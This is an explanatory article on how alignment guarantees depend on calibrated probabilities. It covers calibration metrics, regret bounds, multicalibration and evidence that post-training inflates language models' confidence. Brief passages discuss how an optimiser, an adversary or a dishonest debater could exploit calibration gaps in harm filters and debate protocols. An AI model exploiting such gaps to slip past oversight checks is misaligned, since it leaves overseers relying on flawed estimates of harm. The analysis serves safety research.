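# How much alignment theory depends on calibrated probabilities

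## What calibration means and how it is measured

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The field includes theorems that, for example, a system will not resist shutdown or will refuse a dangerous action under certain conditions. A common condition is that some probability is right, such as the system's estimate that an action will do harm. In these proofs, "right" usually means calibrated, or something loosely called calibrated.

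A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out true. Suppose a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on ten different days, and it rains on seven of them. The forecasts match the frequency. Had it rained on only four, the service would have been overconfident on those days. Ten days settle very little, though: a service whose 70% is exactly right will see exactly seven wet days in ten only about 27% of the time. Calibration is a property of a whole population of cases, and Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, define it that way. Write y for the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false) and p(x) for the forecast in case x. Perfect calibration means

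E[ y | p(x) = v ] = v, for every value v that the forecaster ever announces.

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 70% of days in some town, a service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the machine-learning example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture when half are dogs and half are cats. Two calibrated forecasters can also give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%, because each averages over a different set of days.

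With more than two outcomes, calibration can be defined for each outcome separately or for the full forecast. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two forecasts for sun, rain and snow: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If each forecast is made equally often, and it rains on 20% of the days with the first and 40% of the days with the second, then rain follows a 30% forecast 30% of the time, but neither full forecast is correct. Most measurements on language models avoid this problem because they check only whether the model's answer was correct, which is a yes-or-no outcome.

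### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Measuring calibration requires knowing, for each case, how confident the model is and whether its answer is correct. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) say that most benchmarks already supply both, but they found no calibration figures in the public reports of nine recent model families.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N forecasts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B by its size:

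ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting its true probability. If the chance of rain is 0.7 and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is smallest at q = 0.7. ECE is not proper, because a forecaster can get an ECE of zero by always reporting the base rate.

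AUROC measures ranking quality. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so that guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Three imaginary services, all forecasting the same ten days with seven wet ones, show how the measures come apart (ECE here uses ten equal bins):

| Service | Forecasts | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
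| Base rate | 70% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Perfect | 100% on wet days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflated | 99% on wet days, 98% on dry days | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |

ECE gives the useless service the same score as the perfect one, and AUROC gives the perfect one the same score as a service that is nearly certain of rain on dry days. The Brier score ranks all three sensibly, but it combines different faults into one number, so meteorologists split it into parts: reliability (squared calibration error) minus resolution (how far the frequencies in the bins spread from the base rate) plus uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcomes are to begin with).

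The base-rate trick turns up in real measurements. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, better than the 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. After calibration, stated confidence rarely rose above 0.5, and it had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate.

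ECE also depends on the bins. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common cases, one always false and one always true. A forecaster who says 50% for both has an ECE of zero. If the forecasts change slightly, to 49.9% for the false case and 50.1% for the true one, the ECE without bins rises to 0.499. With bins, the result depends on whether their number is even or odd. An even number puts a boundary at 50% that separates the two cases, so the ECE is still 0.499, while an odd number puts both cases in the middle bin, where their errors cancel.

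Less contrived data have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, binning can make calibration error look smaller but never larger. For one image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that. Small samples can have the opposite effect. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier and found that its measured ECE was systematically large with 200 cases and 15 bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the squared-error version of ECE is consistent without assumptions about the data.

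The choice of bins matters even more for language models because they favour a few round numbers when stating confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its stated confidences. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, even though the answers and confidences were identical. A difference of 0.03 between two published ECE figures may therefore reflect only how the answers were binned.

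### Three things called a model's confidence

A language model writes text in small pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y to a question x gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers very small values, so researchers often take the geometric mean per token. Both measures are based on the probability of a specific string of words. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore split probability between them, although they are true or false together.

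A model can also state its confidence as a number in its reply ("I am 80% sure") or show how confident it is by hedging, asking for clarification, or declining to answer. Users mostly see these two kinds of signal, while a program with access to the model's internals can use the token probabilities.

Token probability and stated confidence can disagree, and the token probability of the same answer can change with the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text that preceded it. The token-probability score averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of the stated confidence stayed at 0.70. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model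 and question set, the change clearly reversed which signal ranked answers better.

Ghosh and colleagues found similar problems with stated confidence. They asked models to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a bet in which a correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and passing scored zero. The rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Anyone who is more than two-thirds sure should take that bet, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated 90% confidence or more. These were small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

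Hedging is a weak sign of error in bigger models too. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with the main subject removed ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). The models didn't hedge in three quarters of their wrong answers, and hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Removing the subject raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39% to 52%, but the models hedged their wrong answers about as often as before.

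A theorem about "the system's probability" does not specify which of these signals an engineer should use. Evidence that one signal is calibrated does not show that the others are.

### Where the probabilities come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so pretraining rewards calibrated token probabilities, at least on text like the training text. Post-training is everything after pretraining. Its first stage is often instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests with good replies.

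Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two replies to a prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score r, to those choices. The fit normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and two points mean 88%. Reward scores are thus probabilities in disguise. Developers then train the language model, in this role called the policy, to earn high reward, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting from the model they started with (the reference). The ideal solution has a simple form:

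new probability of a reply ∝ reference probability · exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's relative odds by about 22,000. After RLHF, token probabilities are therefore no longer forecasts of what text comes next, and there is no general reason to expect them to stay calibrated.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula so that a reply's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability, plus a constant that cancels when two replies answer the same prompt. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons, so DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

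### Five assumptions behind the word "calibrated"

Theorems that lean on good probabilities assume quite different things.

| Assumption | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior | The system updates by Bayes' rule without approximation, and the true hypothesis is among those it considers, with positive prior probability (realizability) |
| Average calibration | Among all cases that get probability p, a fraction p turn out true |
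| Calibration against tests | No test in a stated class can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecaster's probabilities |
| Correct ranking | Cases with higher confidence are likelier to be true, whatever the numbers are |
| Representative sample | A labelled held-out sample comes from the same distribution as future cases |

If the truth is drawn from the system's own prior, an exact posterior gives predictions that are calibrated on average over all the worlds the prior describes, as *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) proves. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) shows that the inference can mislead when the prior does not match the process that generates the truth.

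Realizability ensures that a Bayesian forecaster is calibrated with probability one in a single fixed world, but only in the long run. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, recounts a theorem of the statistician Philip Dawid that a Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to the set of data sequences on which its forecasts fail to be calibrated. If the true process has prior weight w > 0, the prior probability of any event is at least w times its true probability, so any event the forecaster gives probability zero also has true probability zero. The argument does not establish how long calibration takes.

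Without realizability, a forecaster's certainty that it is calibrated is weak evidence that it is. Suppose it snows exactly on the days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. Then no rule for turning past weather into a forecast can be calibrated, but a Bayesian using one would still be sure of being calibrated. Calibration can also fail when outcomes don't depend on the forecast. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) notes that posteriors are not in general well calibrated when the true distribution lies outside the model class.

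*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced calibration against tests. Its example is a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random using the program's predicted probabilities. The program passes if, for every test in a chosen class, the chance of a "yes" differs by at most ε between the two kinds of file. If the tests can also use the predictions themselves, passing is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which is calibration within every group in a stated collection. Otherwise, passing guarantees only that the average prediction is right in each group.

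Multicalibration implies average calibration if the whole population is one of the groups. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) states this in terms of error bounds. Average calibration does not imply multicalibration. For example, a program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival is calibrated overall if 80% of one half survive and 20% of the other, but it is miscalibrated within each half. If the truth is drawn from the prior, an exact posterior is calibrated within every group that can be identified from the information it conditions on.

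A forecaster can be calibrated on average without ranking days correctly, and can rank them correctly without being calibrated. The base-rate service is calibrated but doesn't rank days at all, while the inflated service ranks them perfectly even though its probabilities are very inaccurate. If a service is calibrated, it rains more often on days with a 60% forecast than on days with a 50% forecast. But the 60% group may mix days that have a 90% chance of rain with days that have a 30% chance, and rain is less likely on those 30% days than it is on average in the 50% group.

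Whether a sample is representative does not depend on the forecaster. Representativeness is also the one assumption that can produce average calibration from a bad forecaster, by sorting the model's scores into B bins and replacing each score with the frequency observed in its bin. According to Kumar and colleagues, reaching calibration error ε this way takes roughly B/ε² labelled cases, or about B + 1/ε² if one first fits a smooth curve that suits the data. This recalibration applies only to future cases from the same distribution, and it cannot add information. If the original scores are unrelated to which answers are correct, the recalibrated scores will all be near the base rate.

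## How an error in probabilities becomes a loss in decisions

A wrong probability does harm only through what someone does with it. In the simplest case, a system can either carry out an action or block it. Harm costs 1, and blocking costs a fixed amount τ, the value of what the action would have achieved. If the true probability of harm is q, acting costs q on average, so the best rule is to act when q is at most τ. A system that has only an estimate p applies the same rule to p. Its regret, meaning the value it loses compared with the best decision available, is

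regret = |q − τ| if p and q fall on opposite sides of τ, and 0 otherwise.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to measure the regret that errors cause. With a threshold of τ = 0.10, an estimate of 0.09 for a true risk of 0.01 causes no regret, although it is nine times the true risk, because both are below the threshold. An estimate of 0.11 for a true risk of 0.09 blocks an action that should have gone ahead, and the regret is 0.01. An estimate of 0.05 for a true risk of 0.50 allows an action that should have been blocked, and the regret is 0.40. When the estimate and the true risk fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the regret is the distance from the true risk to the threshold, so it is never larger than the error |q − p|.

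A large average error can therefore be harmless. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who says 40% on half the days and 60% on the other half, when the true frequencies of rain are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their decisions. But someone who takes one when the chance of rain is above 30% does lose, because they carry it on every day with a 40% forecast, when the true frequency is only 20%.

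Shi and colleagues also measured such a loss. They trained a small language model to predict the outcomes of a simulated robot's pushes, then trained it further on comparisons between outcomes, which inflated its estimates of risk. They continued to block the push whenever the estimated risk exceeded 0.23, a threshold that had suited the original model. The model now wrongly blocked the push in about 13% of conditions, up from 1.7%. On a scale where a successful push is worth 1, it scored 0.032 less per decision than a model trained on the same comparisons with a better objective. Raising the threshold to between 0.42 and 0.46 removed the loss, but finding the new threshold required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Much of the loss arose because the model gave probability to physically impossible accidents. When those were excluded, the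 average loss fell below 0.01.

### A bound that holds for every decision

Most decisions involve more than two options, and a forecaster rarely knows what its users will do with a forecast. A slightly weaker bound covers all of them. Let an agent choose an action a, let the outcome y be 0 or 1, and let the utility u(a, y) lie between 0 and 1. If the outcome has probability q, the action is worth

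U(a, q) = q · u(a, 1) + (1 − q) · u(a, 0)

on average. Changing q changes this value by at most the same amount, because u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) differ by at most 1.

Now take all the cases with forecast v, and let c be the frequency with which the outcome actually occurs among them. The agent trusts the forecast and picks the action a that is best at v. The best action for these cases is b, the one that is best at c. Then

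U(b, c) ≤ U(b, v) + |c − v| ≤ U(a, v) + |c − v| ≤ U(a, c) + 2|c − v|.

The first and last steps swap c for v and back, at a price of |c − v| each time. The middle step holds because a is the best action at v. So the agent loses at most 2|c − v| on these cases, and averaging over all forecasts gives

expected regret ≤ 2 · ECE.

Hu and Wu trace this bound to 2023 work by Kleinberg and colleagues. The factor is 1 instead of 2 in the allow-or-block case because the loss from blocking does not depend on the outcome.

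The factor of 2 cannot be improved. Gopalan and Hu show this with an event of probability ½ + ε and a forecaster who always says ½. An agent that scores 1 for guessing the outcome correctly is indifferent between the two guesses. If it breaks ties by guessing "no", it is right with probability ½ − ε, whereas guessing "yes" would make it right with probability ½ + ε. With ε = 0.05, it is right 45% of the time instead of 55%. In their second example, the forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole range and are all too high by ε. Only the few forecasts just above an agent's threshold lead to a wrong decision, so the worst loss on any task is about ε², or 0.0026 for ε = 0.05. In general, the worst loss over all tasks lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. With an ECE of 0.08, an agent loses at most 0.16 on any task and at least 0.0064 on some task.

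This is what graceful degradation looks like: halving the calibration error halves the guaranteed maximum loss. Applying the bound takes some care, though.

- It compares the agent with the best rule that uses only the forecast. A service that announces the base rate every day causes no regret in this sense, however little its forecasts help.
- It scales with the stakes. If utilities range over M instead of 1, the bound is 2M · ECE. With an ECE of 0.02 and a possible disaster 1,000 times as bad as the ordinary stakes, the agent could lose 40 times the ordinary stakes per decision.
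- It needs the ECE without bins, and published figures use bins. Take the forecaster who says 49.9% when the event never happens and 50.1% when it always does, whose ECE is zero with an odd number of bins. Someone who pays 0.3 to carry an umbrella and 1 to get wet would carry it every day and waste 0.15 on average.

### Selection, optimisation and composition

The bound also assumes that the agent faces the same mix of cases as the one used to measure the error. A confidence filter changes that mix. Suppose a system acts only on the share s of cases where it is most confident. If the average error over all cases is e, the kept cases contribute at most e to it, so their average error is at most e/s. With e = 0.02 and s = 10%, that is 0.2. An ordinary model could reach this limit. Suppose it assigns 95% confidence to the tenth of cases that pass the filter, is right in 75% of them, and is perfectly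 calibrated in the rest. Its ECE is exactly 0.02, but the regret bound for the cases that pass is 0.4, which is nearly useless.

The filter only concentrates the error in the cases it lets through. The average loss per incoming case is no higher than before, provided that the system does nothing harmful with the cases it sets aside. But a company that filters 10,000 cases a day to get the 1,000 automated decisions it needs bears the full loss of 0.2 on each of those 1,000.

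When the distribution of cases changes, the density ratio is how many times as likely a case is under the new distribution as under the old one. If this ratio is at most R for every case, the average size of the errors grows by a factor of at most R. For example, a filter that keeps a share s of the cases makes each kept case 1/s times as likely, so R = 1/s.

Errors that cancel out can grow by more than this, because their average starts at zero. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study language models that judge, in place of people, which of two replies is better. Such a judge might overrate the longer reply by 10 percentage points on coding questions and underrate it by 10 points on history questions. On an even mix of the two, the errors cancel out and the judge can pass a calibration check. If the developers then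 request judgements mostly on coding questions, because those seem most informative, the reward they fit will also overrate longer replies. Du and colleagues tested 17 judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. A method that allowed for the judge's bias when choosing comparisons reduced the regret of the resulting policy by 29.1%, relative to a matched method that did not.

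Optimisation is a harsher kind of selection because it favours high estimates, and some estimates are high only because they are wrong. In best-of-n sampling, a model draws n outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest score. The density ratio is at most n, because the chance that a given output appears among the n draws is at most n times its original probability. The average gap between an output's estimated and true value therefore also grows by a factor of at most n. An average error of 0.02 can reach 0.32 with 16 samples, and from 50 samples on the bound rules nothing out, because it has reached 1, the largest possible error. The bound is not very pessimistic, since if 1% of outputs are worthless but get the top score, the output kept from 100 samples is worthless 63% of the time.

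Developers who train a model with reinforcement learning usually limit its drift in another way, with a penalty on the KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio between the new model and the old one, taken over the new model's outputs. The average can stay small even when the ratio for some outputs is enormous. Suppose training raises an output's probability from one in a million to 10% and scales down the rest. The density ratio for that output is 100,000, but the KL divergence is only about 1.06 (in natural-log units). Choosing the best of seven samples can produce a similar divergence, up to 1.09, although the ratio never exceeds 7.

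A flaw that contributed a millionth of the average error before training could thus contribute a tenth afterwards. If the reward is bounded, the penalty limits the factor by which a flaw's contribution can grow, but the limit is too high to be useful. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength β of 0.1, it is about 22,000. If the reward is unbounded, there is no limit. This matters most when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge overestimates are not rare enough for the penalty to limit their effect.

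The third route is composition, where errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of a wrong judgement, the plan has up to a 40% chance of at least one mistake (33% if the mistakes are independent). This chance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the 2% holds for the cases that earlier steps produce. It may not hold, because an early mistake can lead the system into situations where its later estimates are worse.

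Losses grow much faster when the room for error shrinks at every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses debates in which one AI system repeatedly splits a claim into subclaims, down to a depth d. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the majority changes only if a quarter of those studies are wrong, and ρ is 4. To guarantee that the final answer is right with probability above 1 − 5ε, the paper's theorem requires that a dishonest debater gain at most ε/ρ^(d+1) from errors in the probabilities. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3, this limit is 0.00004, so an error that would be trivial in a single decision can invalidate the guarantee for a deep argument.

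### Groups that the forecast ignores

The e/s rule for a filter works with ECE only if the filter uses nothing but the forecast. Suppose a system assigns every request a 5% chance of causing harm, and 5% of requests do cause harm. Its ECE is zero. But one recognisable kind of request may always be harmful and all others safe. With a threshold of 10%, the system lets everything through. For someone who sends only the harmful kind, its estimates are wrong by 95 percentage points, even though any multiple of its ECE is still zero.

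Calibration does not constrain which of the cases with the same forecast turn out well, so any feature that the forecast ignores can separate the good cases from the bad ones. An optimiser or an adversary will often choose cases by such features.

Calibrating a forecast separately for a few large groups can still lead to bad decisions within those groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender that gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability is the community's average, the forecasts are calibrated there, but the lender still turns away members who would have repaid. Calibration for every conceivable group would require perfect predictions, which no limited sample can provide. As a compromise, they propose multicalibration, which requires an error of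 at most α within every group in a stated collection, such as all groups defined by a combination of four attributes. The groups may overlap. The regret bound is then roughly 2α within each group, and it holds for selected cases as long as the selection amounts to choosing one of those groups.

Their algorithm starts with any forecaster and looks for a group and a forecast value where the average outcome is off by more than α. It shifts the forecasts for those cases to match that average, and repeats until it finds no more violations. Each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities, which limits the number of rounds. Multicalibration therefore sacrifices almost no accuracy, since the resulting squared error is within 6α of that of the best forecaster in any chosen benchmark set.

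The price is in data and computation. If every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, the original algorithm needs on the order of

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

labelled cases. Adding more groups is cheap, because only the logarithm of their number counts. Halving α takes about 45 times as much data, and protecting groups of 1% instead of 10% takes about 32 times as much. Running time is the harder limit, since the algorithm checks the groups one by one, and combinations of attributes quickly produce an astronomical number of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a general shortcut would also solve weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance when no rule in the class fits the data well. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the time must grow at least as some fixed power of the number of groups.

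Decision calibration restricts the decisions instead of the groups. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) considers forecasts over many classes, such as the possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. Calibrating the full forecast can take exponentially more data as the number of classes grows, but a clinic that only chooses between treating and not treating doesn't need full calibration. A forecaster is decision calibrated if users can correctly compute their average loss from its forecasts. This must hold for every loss function with at most K actions and every decision rule that is optimal under some such loss function. A user who follows the rule that is optimal for their own loss function then can't do better by switching to another of those rules, and knows the average loss in advance.

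The amount of data required is now polynomial in the number of actions, the number of classes and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Finding the worst violation is still hard, so Zhao and colleagues replace the search with a smooth approximation that they can optimise by gradient descent. In their test on skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses, the true loss was generally much greater than the loss computed from the original forecasts. After about five rounds of recalibration, the two nearly matched. On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, the gain was smaller and the method overfitted more. However, decision calibration doesn't protect the ignored groups, because it covers only decision rules based on the forecast alone.

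Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a stated class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated from the forecast. It covers decision rules that use both the forecast and the features of the case, and the argument for the regret bound is almost unchanged. A decision rule and its utility together form a test, so if the class contains that test, the rule's average utility differs by at most ε between simulated and real outcomes. On simulated outcomes, trusting the forecast does at least as well as any other rule, even one that uses every feature of the case. Switching from real outcomes to simulated ones and back adds an error of at most ε each time, so on real outcomes the average utility of an agent that trusts the forecast is at most 2ε below that of any other rule in the class.

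The computation this requires depends on how much access the tests have to the forecaster. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. Below, s is the size of a test written as a circuit, and d is the number of bits that describe a case.

| What a test can use | Size of forecaster that suffices |
|---|---|
| The case and its outcome | about s/ε² |
| Also the forecast for that case | about s/ε² |
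| Also the forecasts for up to q other cases of its choice | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| The forecaster's full code (tests of polynomial size) | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

At the third level, with ε = 0.1, the exponent is 100 before any constant factor. Better algorithms probably can't avoid this. Dwork and colleagues show that, if a well-studied counting problem on networks is as hard as computer scientists believe, the forecaster's size cannot be polynomial in the size of the tests and 1/ε.

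Passing the tests also doesn't make the probabilities true. Suppose that half of all cases are certain to end in harm and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient computation can tell which is which. A forecaster that always says 50% passes every efficient test, although it is wrong by 50 points in every case. Passing can be enough against opponents with limited computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this in their debate protocol, which gives the side that assigns probabilities somewhat more computation than its opponent. The guarantee doesn't hold against a search that can compute more than the tests could. If that search can find the harmful half, the forecaster is wrong by the full 50 points on the cases the search selects.

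## What post-training does to calibration, and whether it can be undone

How useful those bounds are depends on how large the error in the probabilities is, and in language models much of that error appears during post-training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that language models can often judge whether their own answers are right. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) found that the base model, before post-training, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that RLHF made its calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites several later studies that agree.

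Developers seem to have published few such figures since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3, though all nine reports give results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. They offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who work with open-weight models because they need both the base and post-trained versions.

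### Base and post-trained models compared

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison. It tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version, on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and works. The paper measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer. The last column below shows what fraction of the answers given with at least 95% confidence were wrong.

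| Model | ECE, base → post-trained | Wrong answers at 95%+ confidence | Share of 95%+ answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

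When a base model was at least 95% confident, it was wrong at most 4% of the time, within the 5% limit for a calibrated model. After post-training, the number of confident errors was 10 to 35 times as high. Part of that increase came from the models giving two to four times as many confident answers overall. The error rate among confident answers rose less, by a factor of 3 to 10, but a filter that accepts every answer above 95% confidence would now let through errors at two to five times the intended 5% limit. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors by hand and confirmed 493 as real mistakes.

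Sampling several answers doesn't reliably expose these errors. Huang and colleagues grouped sampled answers by meaning and calculated how widely they spread over the groups, a measure called semantic entropy. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in the post-trained models, barely better than guessing. Huang and colleagues also drew ten new samples for each confident error, and 68% of the errors recurred with the same false answer.

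It isn't clear whether the 0.51 covers all answers or only the confident ones. A related measure, the agreement among ten samples, scored 0.54 and 0.52 on confident answers alone, which suggests that the 0.51 also covers only those. If so, it exaggerates the damage, because ranking answers that all have at least 95% confidence is harder than ranking a full set. Even among these confident answers, the spread of the model's final token distribution gave an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, so token probabilities retain some ranking information when the samples agree.

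The study has two other weaknesses. First, its main results show accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points after post-training, while its breakdown by question set shows accuracy rising (for Mistral-7B on PopQA, from 28.5% to 38.2%). ECE depends on accuracy, so the exact ECE values are doubtful, although both sets of results show a large rise in confident errors. Second, the confidence measure depends on how a model words its answers. One instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replied in whole sentences, and ordinary variation in words like "the" and "official" lowered its average confidence. Only 13 of its errors had confidence above 95%, compared with 186 for its base model, but with the threshold at 80% it had more confident errors, 1,473 against 1,341.

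Part of the rise comes from the chat format, the layout and markers used to show a model that it is replying to a user. Huang and colleagues also ran post-trained models without it and attribute "the vast majority" of the rise to the change in the models' weights, but their counts don't support this. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 1,630 after post-training with the chat format, and 864 without it, so removing the format removed about half of the rise. For Qwen3-8B it removed about two thirds, and for LLaMA-3-8B about 85%. The paper's introduction puts the remaining errors at 4.1 to 6.0 times the base level, but its detailed results give 4.1 to 13.7 times. The prompts for the base models also included two worked examples, while those for the post-trained models without the chat format included none.

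On multiple-choice questions, the changes to the weights matter much more than the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, reading confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 after post-training without the chat format, and 0.220 with it, while accuracy rose by almost 5 points. The format may have mattered less here because a one-letter answer leaves no room for variation in wording. In all three model families, the larger model lost less calibration than the smaller one. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. Extrapolating from small open models to frontier systems may therefore overstate the damage.

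### Why training for reward inflates confidence

Training for reward sharpens token probabilities even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Suppose a model's evidence on some kind of question supports answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1. Over many such questions, A's average reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.2. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of A by exp((0.8 − 0.2)/β). With β = 0.1 this is about 400, so the odds go from 4 to 1 to about 1,600 to 1. The model now answers A 99.9% of the time, although A is correct only 80% of the time.

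*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a similar argument about common training algorithms. Pretraining and supervised tuning fit the model's distribution to data, while reinforcement learning moves probability towards any output that earns even slightly more reward than average. Many rounds of this bring the model close to certainty.

That can't be the full explanation, because the rise begins before training uses any reward. Huang and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a post-training recipe for LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so their length can't explain the trend.

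| Stage | Wrong answers at 95%+ confidence | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 0.3% |
| After supervised tuning | 258 | 1.2% |
| After DPO | 621 | 2.8% |
| After reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers | 852 | 3.8% |

Supervised tuning uses the same proper scoring rule as pretraining, yet it quadrupled the confident errors. One explanation is that the rule rewards calibration only on the training replies. If those replies answer every question firmly, including questions whose answers the model never learned, the model predicts them most accurately by answering firmly too. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues (2023), which also identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of poor calibration.

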